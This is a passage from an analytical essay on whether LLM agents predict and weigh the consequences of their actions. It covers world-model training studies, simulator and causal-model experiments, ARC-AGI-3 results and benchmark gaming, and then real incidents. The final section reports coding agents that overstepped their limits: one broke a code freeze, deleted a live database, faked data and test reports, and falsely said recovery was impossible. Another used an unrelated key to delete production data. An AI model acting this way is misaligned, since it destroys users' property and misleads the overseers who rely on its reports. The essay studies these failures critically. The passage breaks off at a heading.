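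Newer and larger models predict a wider range of environments, though far from perfectly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes models trained on more than ten million records of agents using search engines, terminals, phones and other software. On the team's own benchmark, a language model grades each prediction against the real outcome. The larger of the two models scored 58.7, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 56.6. The scores measure the quality of the predictions, not the percentage that were correct.

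In one experiment, the team gave a model this last stage of training only on terminal commands. Its scores also rose on search, from 20.2 to 32.0, and on software engineering, from 52.0 to 63.5. The team concludes that the model learned something general about how environments respond to actions. That may be right, but the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model could also have learned to write the kind of careful prediction that the grader scores highly.

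These results count against the strongest version of Sutton's claim, since a small language model learned to predict what would happen in a simulated household almost perfectly. But it learned from records of what had happened, which is close to the kind of learning Sutton recommends.

### Training on the wrong outcomes

Practice at prediction also seems to improve agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports gains of 9.0 to 11.3 points on three agent benchmarks after prediction training that involved no tool calls. The team attributes the gains to the agent learning to simulate the environment's response before acting. But training can change a model in many ways, and a comparison with a model without the prediction training doesn't show which change produced the gains.

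Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, separated these effects by deliberately training models on wrong outcomes. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and the same kind of household tasks. During training, the model reads the history and an action, reasons, and predicts the next reply. A program then gives the prediction a score, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Three versions of the model differed only in where the score came from:

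- **True outcomes:** the score measures how similar the prediction is to the reply that really followed.
- **Mismatched outcomes:** the score measures how similar it is to a real reply from some other moment. After opening the fridge, for example, the model might score well by describing what someone saw on a desk.
- **Coin flips:** the score is random.

Another language model then judged predictions about 1,200 new situations. The researchers also had each version attempt the household tasks, with and without a list of the commands available at each step.

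| Training | Correct predictions | Success with a list | Success without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| True outcomes | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched outcomes | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

With the list, training on true outcomes raised success by 25.8 percentage points. Training on mismatched outcomes produced 89% of that gain, and training on coin flips produced 73%. Without the list, the model that predicted best was the least successful of the three trained versions.

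Che and colleagues write that mismatched outcomes lowered prediction accuracy by 29.8%, but the drop was 29.8 percentage points, so the model lost more than half of its correct predictions. Task success fell by less than three points. They also report that coin-flip training improved a web-browsing agent by 14.3%, which is a relative gain. The share of tasks the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts rose five points, from 34.8% to 39.8%.

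As with the taxi models, measured success rates give a likelihood ratio. Suppose an observer considers an agent equally likely to be the version trained on true outcomes or the one trained on mismatched outcomes. If the agent completes a task with the list, the ratio is 37.3 / 34.6, or about 1.08, so the observer's confidence that it is the better predictor rises from 50% to 52%. Without the list, the ratio is 9.0 / 14.5, and a success lowers that confidence from 50% to 38%.

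Much of the improvement came from fixing faults more basic than a lack of foresight. Before training, 63% of the model's steps with the list led to no action, for example because it wrote a faulty command. It also spent 25% of its steps repeating itself. All three kinds of training cut the share of steps without an action to between 14 and 20%, and the share spent on repetition to about 2 or 3%.

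In one run, the version trained on mismatched outcomes had to heat an apple. Standing at an open microwave with the apple in its hand, it reasoned that heating the apple there wouldn't work because there was no apple inside. It considered the stove but then tried the microwave anyway. This heated the apple, and the agent completed the task. The agent had predicted that the action would fail, so its success is not evidence that it understood the consequence.

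The audit shows only that most of the gain didn't depend on learning to state correct predictions. The model may still have known something about what its actions would do when it chose them. Mismatched training pushed its prediction score well below the untrained model's 45.8%, but the model probably didn't forget how microwaves work. It may have learned to write wrong answers when asked for a prediction, while still using what it knew to choose actions.

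Che and colleagues found the same pattern in a science environment, where prediction accuracy was 71.7% after training on true outcomes and 10.1% after training on mismatched ones. But the task success rates were 1.7% and 1.1%, too low for us to conclude much from them.

### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, used the puzzle game Sokoban to test whether prediction helps. The player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares and can't pull them, so a box in the wrong corner stays there for good. In most household tasks, by contrast, an agent that opens the wrong drawer can open another.

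In one study, researchers had a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, play while writing down the current position, a plan, and the position it expected after its moves. They then replaced both positions in these records with the true ones, fine-tuned the model on the corrected records, and trained it by reward in the usual way. The model solved 36.3% of the puzzles. A version with a plan but no prediction solved 25.6%, and one with a prediction but no separate plan solved 28.9%.

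Chen and colleagues present the drop from 36.3% to 25.6% as the effect of removing the prediction. But the version without prediction is ordinary reward training, with the same scores as their baseline. It also skipped the fine-tuning stage, so some of the 10.7 points could come from the extra training, as in the household tasks.

Their other comparisons are better evidence. When they fine-tuned the model on the same kind of records with the positions blanked out, it gained nothing. They also ran a series in which the model received the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets:

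| Training, with coordinates supplied | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Reward training only | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuning on true positions, then reward training | 59.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own guesses, then reward training | 39.2% |

All three versions had the same information while playing. In Sokoban, training on wrong predictions left the model worse off than no prediction training, whereas in the household experiment it barely hurt performance. This fits the idea that accurate foresight matters more when mistakes are permanent. But the two experiments also differ in model size and type of training, and the Sokoban figures come from single runs.

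The coordinates alone raised success from 25.6% to 52.7%, a larger gain than the predictions produced, so much of the model's trouble was with reading the board. Similarly, a booking agent that misreads 14:20 as 12:40 will get the connection wrong even if it understands the consequences of a booking.

Accurate prediction didn't fully explain the model's improvement either. During reward training, the share of correct predictions rose from 31.9% to about 46.6% and then mostly levelled off, while the model kept improving at the puzzle. Its skill was also very specific to the small board. On a larger board with two boxes, it solved 0.9% of the puzzles. On Frozen Lake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, it succeeded 15.9% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model.

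### A perfect simulator that most agents used badly

Researchers can also give an agent predictions that are certain to be right, instead of training it to predict. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment. At each step, an agent could try an action in the copy, see the result, and then decide what to do in the real environment. The tasks were Frozen Lake, Sokoban, moving around a simulated home, and handling objects with a robot arm. The models could all read images and ranged from the small GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.

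| Agent | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

The other three models also did worse with the simulator. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell further on every kind of task.

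Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the agents' failures. Some agents kept planning without making progress, some repeated the same actions, and others misread the simulated results. Agents often simulated only the action they already favoured, without comparing it with an alternative.

Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, but this doesn't mean that the calls caused the failures. Hard puzzles could lead to both more simulator calls and more failures.

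The design may also have a flaw. In the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action counts toward the agent's step limit, just as a real one does. An agent that simulates everything first may run out of steps, which could account for part of the decline, especially when simulation was compulsory.

Only the GPT-5 models improved on average. GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 89% on Frozen Lake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban. Each game seems to have had 64 puzzles, judging by the published fractions, so the Sokoban gain is about five puzzles. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that not all language models fail in this way. The study did not test Claude or Gemini, and today's leading models are much stronger than any of the nine it tested.

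A stricter arrangement worked better. An agent can't undo a purchase in the online shop, so Li and colleagues had their trained predictor check each purchase first. If it predicted success, the agent bought the item. Otherwise, the agent kept shopping. With up to two checks, all seven agents improved. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 32.4% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 61% to 65% with up to four checks, but only to 62% with up to fifty.

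Here a fixed rule, not the agent, determined when to simulate and how to use the result. The forecast was about whether the purchase would satisfy the request, so it was partly a second opinion on the product. The same setup could stop a booking agent from paying for a flight that lands too late for a connection to Madeira, but only if the predictor had information about that connection.

### A correct causal model at the service desk

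A causal model covers many questions at once, while a simulator handles them one at a time, so a causal model should be more useful if the agent can apply it. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027; released October 2026) tested this in the two customer-service settings of τ-bench.

Song and Cai first proved that collecting more records can't in general solve the problem in the earlier example of fares and missed connections, where a hidden factor affected both what people did and how things turned out. They then tested the theory in an artificial system where they could adjust the hidden factor. As they strengthened it, the average squared error of the record-based model rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while that of the correct causal model stayed at 0.04.

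Their own method tries to infer causes from agents' past actions. It records each action in one part of the system, such as payments, and looks for a change that repeatedly follows in another, such as deliveries. Before an agent acts, the method checks whether the necessary earlier steps have happened and predicts the effects on other parts. If it finds a conflict, the agent has to revise its action. Afterwards, the method compares the prediction with what happened.

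| What the agent received | Shop desk | Airline desk |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| A model of which events usually follow which | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The true causal structure | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Song and Cai's method | 54.9% | 39.1% |

Agents given the correct and complete causal structure didn't do best at either desk. At the airline desk, they did worse than agents given a simple record of what usually follows what. If causal knowledge were enough, they should have done best at both.

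One reason could be that the agents didn't use the causal information. In a separate test, Song and Cai highlighted the agent's current goal without changing that information, and success with the true structure rose from 45% to 75%. The agent had the relevant facts both times, but acted on them more often when their purpose was clear. Highlighting the goal might also help an agent with no causal model, though, so the increase may not all come from better use of the causal facts.

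Several of the percentages match fractions of 21 (11 out of 21 is 52.4%, for instance), which suggests that each run had only about 21 tasks. If so, the true structure and Song and Cai's method differed by about half a task at the shop, and the true structure did worse than the simple record by two tasks at the airline. Song and Cai describe their agent results as targeted comparisons, not precise rankings. The finding that true causal information doesn't guarantee success is plausible, but the ranking of the methods is much less certain.

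### Foresight that is unnecessary, unused or unstated

In these experiments, how well agents predict the results of their actions doesn't always match how well they do the tasks, for at least three possible reasons. The tasks may not need foresight, the agents may have foresight but fail to use it, or they may use it without writing it down.

The household tasks fit the explanation that foresight is unnecessary. Someone can find an apple by opening cupboards one by one, and a wrong guess wastes only a step. A model that stops repeating itself and writes valid commands will succeed more often even if its forecasts get worse. The explanation fits less well with Sokoban, where training on wrong positions hurt performance, and with the online shop, where checking before the irreversible step helped every agent.

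The results with the simulator and the true causal structure fit the second explanation better. In both cases the agent had correct information about consequences, and often did no better than without it. LeCun's requirement is therefore too weak a test of understanding in the working sense used here, because an agent may be able to predict the results of its actions, or have a perfect tool for predicting them, and still choose as if it couldn't.

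For the idea that agents predict without saying so, the best evidence comes from inside the models. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in several ways and tested it in unfamiliar surroundings:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| Copying the true next replies word for word | 2.1% |
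| Rewards for predictions close in meaning | 31.8% |
| Rewards for completing tasks | 71.9% |
| Rewards for predictions, then for completing tasks | 81.8% |

Li and colleagues produced their nearly perfect household predictor by training it to copy real replies. Here the same general kind of training left the model almost unable to act. Evidently, a model can lose the habits it needs as an agent while learning to imitate an environment. Rewarding predictions for their meaning improved the model's ability to act, and it still helped after the model was also trained on tasks.

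Xu and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of reward changed the model's internal connections. Both changed how the model responded to largely the same features of its input, but they pushed its output in different directions. When the researchers kept only the part of the task training that relied on the features most important for prediction, the model's success rate was 79.7%, barely below the 81.8% it reached with all of the task training. So the model seems to choose actions using many of the same cues that it uses to predict their results, as one would expect if it took consequences into account without writing them down. But the shared cues don't prove that it does, since a shortcut could also depend on where the apple is.

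The main comparison also lacks a version trained first on mismatched outcomes and then on tasks. Given what Che and colleagues found, some of the ten-point gain might have appeared even with mismatched outcomes. Running that version would test this with fairly little effort.

The proof that a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because none of these agents succeeds across nearly as wide a range of goals as the proof requires. Most of the experiments that changed a model's training used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A leading model today would probably make far fewer basic errors, so foresight could affect its success rate more. It might also make more of its predictions without writing them out.

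Testers can check a booking agent for all three by changing either the flight time or the agent's forecast. In the case of the traveller with the onward flight to Madeira, the agent writes down, before it pays, whether she will make the connection. In one version of the test, the testers move the Madeira flight from 15:10 to 19:00. In the other, they leave the flight at 15:10 but change the agent's written forecast from "she will miss it" to "she will make it", and let the agent continue.

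| Type of agent | Madeira flight moved to 19:00 | Only the written forecast changed |
|---|---|---|
| Always buys the cheapest ticket | Buys the €96 ticket, as before | Buys the €96 ticket, as before |
| Writes a correct forecast but ignores it | Forecast changes, purchase doesn't | Purchase doesn't change |
| Chooses by its written forecast | Switches from the early plane to the €96 ticket | Switches to the €96 ticket |
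| Predicts without relying on what it wrote | Switches to the €96 ticket | Stays with the early plane |

An agent might also stay with the early plane because it rereads the departure time and notices that the forecast is wrong. That would be a good sign too, and the trajectory should show the correction. To rule out this explanation, the testers could show the agent the departure time only once, then remove it from the record along with the original forecast. But an agent that predicts silently may need to see the time again when it chooses, so it could fail for lack of information.

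## Games without instructions: learning consequences from nothing

An agent that steers the woman in Manchester away from the €96 flight may have worked out that she would miss her plane to Madeira, or it may just be repeating advice, and either would usually lead to the same purchase. People have written so much about tight connections, refund disputes and lost suitcases that a language model's training data probably describes the effects of most things one can do on a booking site.

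Under the working definition of understanding, an agent's knowledge of consequences can come from reading. A traveller who has only read about missed connections can still avoid one. But a tester can't tell how such an agent would cope with an action that nobody has described. Some researchers therefore invent environments with their own rules and give the agent no instructions, so it can learn what an action does only by trying it. If it then reaches its goals in few moves, it has presumably learned something about consequences, because blind trial and error would take many more.

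This argument assumes that the environment is new to the model and that blind trial and error fails, and both assumptions need checking.

### Exploring first, getting the task later

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose WorldTest, a method that separates learning from testing. The agent first explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward, and can reset it to the starting state at any time. It then gets a task in a changed version of the environment. It knows in advance what kind of task to expect but not the details, so it can't prepare by rehearsing a single routine.

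They applied the method in AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Coloured objects move and interact under hidden rules, some of which imitate growing plants or sandcastles. In 17 of the worlds, the same action can have different results by chance. The player can press arrow keys, click on a square or wait. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

- **Predicting hidden parts:** the agent watches a sequence with some of the grid covered, then picks what is under the cover in the last frame from six options.
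- **Planning:** the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resets.
- **Noticing a changed rule:** one rule changes while the agent is playing, and it has to name the first step at which the world behaved differently. A late answer earns partial credit and a premature one earns nothing.

Predicting hidden parts is similar to predicting the next state in a known environment. Noticing a changed rule requires more, because an agent can only detect the change if it expected something else to happen.

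Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was near the maximum and higher than every model's on all three kinds of task, but it doesn't describe a typical participant. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th-percentile score because many online participants make little effort. On a planning task, which is scored 0 or 1, the human score is therefore 1 even if only five of the twenty succeed. Each model had a single attempt. The result shows that attentive people can learn these worlds, but it probably exaggerates how far behind the models were.

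The models lost to people, but the difference in how they explored is more interesting than the margin. Claude never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds, while people used it in all of them. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. On a scale where 1 means identical moves before and after, people scored 0.64 and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. Repeating the same moves from the same starting point with one change lets a player find out what that change does.

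People also waited much more often than the models did, but I wouldn't read much into this, because the game ran in real time for people and counted any pause as a decision to wait.

When the models did meet contradictory evidence, they often ignored it. In the hidden-parts tasks, some noted in their reasoning that the new frames contradicted the rules they had learned, but still answered using the old rules. Warrier and colleagues don't claim that better use of resets would have closed the gap, since they only observed the difference. Scores also varied with the wording of the instructions, but people scored well above the models with every wording.

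### How a game in ARC-AGI-3 works

In AutumnBench, the agent is at least told its task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games in which the player has to discover the goal as well. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: an undo, a click and five keys whose effects nobody explains.

The designers banned letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared the games with one another. If a single program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too alike.

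*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes parts of one game, LS20, in which the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates or recolours the symbol, moving uses up energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine the rules in new ways.

For each completed level, the score compares the number of actions the agent took, a, with a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among the people who finished that level on their first try:

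score = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25% and one that takes 200 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and beating the baseline earns only a small bonus. This scoring is meant to penalise blind search, which can clear surprisingly many levels. In a trial competition in 2025, the winning program cleared 18 levels mainly by learning which actions changed the picture.

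When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores are too low to be explained by slow play alone. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number of actions, so an agent earns at least (1/5)² = 4% on any level it completes. The levels Opus completed therefore made up at most about an eighth of the total weight.

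By November the benchmark was close to solved. The table combines figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with ARC Prize's published results. All the figures come from games that ARC Prize keeps off the internet.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Best score in any set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
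| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state.

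### Winning a level with the wrong theory

Failures from earlier in the year show that a later level can expose a misunderstanding that did not prevent success on an earlier one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays together with the models' reasoning. In the game KA59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleports the active character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus turned its theory into "click each target to fill it" and never recovered.

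This resembles a near miss at the airline desk, but an airline task ends once the agent passes by luck. A game continues to another level, where a theory that worked by luck has to work again under different conditions, so each game also tests whether the theory transfers.

In other runs, the model knew what individual actions did but failed because it couldn't combine them. In CD82, Opus found that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the bucket and then dip it to reproduce the target picture.

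GPT-5.5 mistook LS20 for the arcade game Breakout, and both models kept misidentifying unrelated games as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. Although a model has not been trained on descriptions of an invented environment, it has been trained on descriptions of thousands of others.

### A theory that the agent can run

Zeng and colleagues designed a system, Schema, to expose wrong theories sooner. The agent writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next frame. The surrounding software tests this program against everything that has happened so far and reports each mismatch. The agent can then use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves. During real play, the software compares every prediction with the result and stops the plan at the first mismatch.

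On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with an ordinary coding tool, in which it could also keep notes and run code. The researchers then removed one part at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for a plan | 59.2% |
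| Theory written in prose | 58.8% |
| No check during play | 52.4% |

One run without the search separates the two halves of the working definition. When the agent reached level 5 of LS20, its program reproduced all 252 transitions the agent had seen. The agent could tell what would follow from its actions, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system. In a run without the check during play, the agent assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It continued for 42 actions after the first failed prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

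Most agents did no better when Qian and colleagues gave them a perfect simulator. Here, agents gained a lot from imperfect simulators they had written themselves. The models here were much stronger, which may fully explain the difference, but Schema also doesn't rely on the agent to notice when a forecast has failed.

The 99.2% needs some caution because anyone can study the public games while designing a system. ARC Prize refuses to count scores on them, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying recorded human moves. The program is a small working version of Block's table. The agent Tycho also reports 100% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

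Zeng and colleagues have some evidence that Schema isn't tailored to these games, since it also helped on a set of 21 text games from another benchmark, DiG-bench. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 11 of them without Schema and 19 with it. At maximum effort, it won 19 without Schema and all 21 with it.

### Why a low score may mislead

The standard set-up limited what models could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to the news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, without provider-specific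 settings, to keep comparisons fair.

Both positions are reasonable, but they address different questions. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that its score depends heavily on memory. In the standard set-up, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum. With OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's earlier work, it scored between 98% and 100% at each of those levels. It reached 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). Thinking longer seems to help mostly when the model has to keep working the game out again. Booking agents normally keep a record of what they have done, so the score with memory is more relevant to them.

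Perception may have held back the early models too. In an experiment in *DiG-bench* (2026), researchers rewrote five ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. People had clearly needed fewer steps than models in the original games, but this advantage didn't reappear in the text versions. The result is suggestive at best, because some of the puzzles are spatial and the researchers couldn't copy the logic exactly.

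Some evidence also suggests that perception doesn't explain every failure. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without software from a team at Duke University and 97.1% with it, using the same grids. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the software. The model could evidently read the grid in the first game once it had a suitable strategy, but the strategy didn't carry over to the second.

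The human baseline is also demanding. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scored 40% would therefore be playing about as well as many people, even though its score looks like a failure.

### Why a high score may mislead

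Developers can train models on imitations of a test. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, in which numbers stand for colours, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. A developer could likewise generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3, deliberately or as part of a broader training programme.

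Zeng and colleagues note that models whose training data ends before the benchmark's release score at most 30% in the standard set-up. The much higher scores came later, which could be because developers trained models on similar games or simply because models improved, as they did in many other fields over the same months.

Such training may teach a model to change one thing at a time and write down the result, which is a skill it can use anywhere. But it may instead teach a catalogue of common game rules, in which case the model is again relying on recall, from a different source. The hidden games share few rules with the public ones, which makes a catalogue less useful, though nobody outside the companies knows what the models have practised on.

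Entries to ARC Prize's own competition are easier to inspect, because they run without internet access and winners have to publish their methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an openly available model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games. The agent tests each guess about the rules with a few actions, then records in a file whether it was right. These records are much better evidence of learning than the score, since they show the agent's conclusions about the rules before it acted on them.

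### From a game to a booking

Apart from some of the easy first levels, ARC Prize accepted only levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts. If an agent that learns the rules passes such a level 70% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at least 7,000 compared with random play, whereas the ratio for an ordinary booking was barely above 1. But an agent could also pass because it already knows many similar games. Nobody has measured how often such an agent would pass, but the ratio compared with it must be far lower than 7,000. Still, an agent that gets through game after game of hidden levels as quickly as a person has almost certainly learned some consequences from its own actions, which a completed booking can't show.

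Performance in these games is evidence of what an agent could do when handling bookings. If GPT-6.2 Astra strands a traveller in Lisbon, it will be hard to argue that the model can't work out how one event leads to another, though it may have failed to do so that time. An agent has to investigate an unfamiliar game, but when a booking page is full of familiar words, it may assume it already knows what will happen. The game's grid also shows most of what matters, whereas the traveller's onward ticket is in a mailbox that the agent has to think of opening.

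ARC Prize argues that agents at work will face unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools, and will fail there in the same ways as in the games. WorldTest suggests a way to check this. Testers could invent an airline with amber, blue and grey fares, and let the agent explore a practice copy of its website with play money. There, the agent might learn that changing an amber ticket removes the suitcase from the booking. It would then serve a customer on the live site, where the rule applies to blue tickets instead. One line on the payment page would mention this. An agent that only remembers "avoid amber" could sell the customer a blue ticket.

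The live site would also lack a reset button, so the games are a poor guide to how an agent would handle mistakes there. In a game, a player can find out that a refuelling station works only once by wasting it, then start the level again. The score counts actions, so a disastrous move lowers it no more than a harmless one unless the agent has to repeat some of the level. An agent could reach 100% even if it learned certain rules by making such mistakes, as long as it did so quickly. An agent that learned this way on a real booking site would spend the customer's money on its mistakes.

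## Capable agents that did damage: not knowing, not checking or not weighing

Agents have made damaging mistakes on live systems while doing work they usually do well. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company whose service writes software from plain-English requests, deleted a customer's live database. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted records that car-rental firms needed to hand over their cars. Both agents could write working software, so explaining the deletions requires looking at what went wrong just before them.

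### A deletion during a freeze

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) follows his posts. On 12 July he was delighted with a prototype that had taken a few hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false test reports, and then he found that it had deleted his database.

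Lemkin had declared a freeze, so nobody was to change the code or the data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent's instructions included the words "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. In The Register's account, Lemkin mentions these warnings while discussing several errors, including a set of 4,000 fictional people, so it is less clear what all of them forbade.

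The agent wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked instead of thinking". It called the deletion a catastrophic failure and, at his request, rated its severity at 95 out of 100. It told him that he couldn't restore the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried the restore function, and it worked. On 20 July he asked for another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

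Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones, improved the restore function, gave the agent access to internal documentation, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss (Fortune, 2025; SaaStr). SaaStr objects that a planning mode still doesn't enforce a freeze. In July the freeze was only a request in a chat, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from ignoring it.

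The Stack points out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so the public record of this well-known case is incomplete. It also says "production" overstates the importance of a database for an app he had built in days. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are much less capable than today's models.

### Nine seconds in April 2026

The second agent used a better model and did something similar. Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying things out. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what followed:

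1. The agent hit a mismatch in its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.
2. It looked for a digital key that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this key for managing web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions.
3. It sent a single delete command. Railway's software carried this out at once, without asking for confirmation.
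4. The volume held the live database, and the backups stored with it disappeared too. The whole thing took nine seconds.

The next morning, customers came to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them as customers. Crane used a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment histories and emails. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Railway confirmed that it later recovered the data. At the time, users could undo a deletion made through Railway's website for 48 hours, but not one sent by a program. Abdelwahab writes for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that both kinds of deletion now have the 48-hour delay.

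### Three explanations

An agent might delete a live database for any of three reasons, which also apply to bookings:

| Explanation | The trip to Madeira | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | The agent doesn't know that airlines stop accepting suitcases before departure | It doesn't know that deleting a volume also removes the backups |
| Not checking | It knows about suitcase deadlines but never opens the mailbox with the onward ticket | It knows what deletion does but assumes that the volume holds only test data |
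| Not weighing | It could say that she will miss the plane, and pays anyway | It could say that customers will lose their records, and deletes them anyway |

An agent that doesn't know what its action would lead to fails the first half of the working definition, and one that doesn't weigh the consequences fails the second. An agent that doesn't check has the general knowledge but lacks a fact about the present state, so it guesses wrong. The agents with near misses at the airline desk also guessed, but they happened to be right.

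The explanations call for different remedies. Documentation helps an agent that doesn't know, and a required lookup helps one that doesn't check. Neither helps much with an agent that has the facts and ignores them. That agent needs a lock or a human who must approve the command.

The PocketOS case looks mostly like a failure to check. The agent seems to have assumed that a deletion made while working in staging would affect only staging. But a wrong belief about the volume doesn't explain why it went looking for a key that nobody had given it for this job. An agent that gave any weight to the limits of its task would have stopped at the login problem and asked.

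The Replit case is harder to classify. The same database was used for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised either, so the agent may have thought it was deleting test data. That would explain the deletion, but not why the agent broke the freeze, which covered every change to every database. Perhaps it gave the freeze no weight, or perhaps, after more than 100 hours of work, the instruction was no longer in the text the model could see. We can't tell which without the full record.

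The agent may not have known that its statement about restoring the data was false. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. But The Stack notes that Replit's public quick-start guide describes a restore function that covers database changes. If the agent could read that guide, it failed to check. Either way, it should have said that it didn't know.

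Other reported cases may be clearer examples of not knowing. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere. An agent that doesn't recognize a junction can delete the contents of a folder it never meant to touch. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* identifies the agent as Claude Code and describes the deletion as alleged.

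### Why the apology is poor evidence

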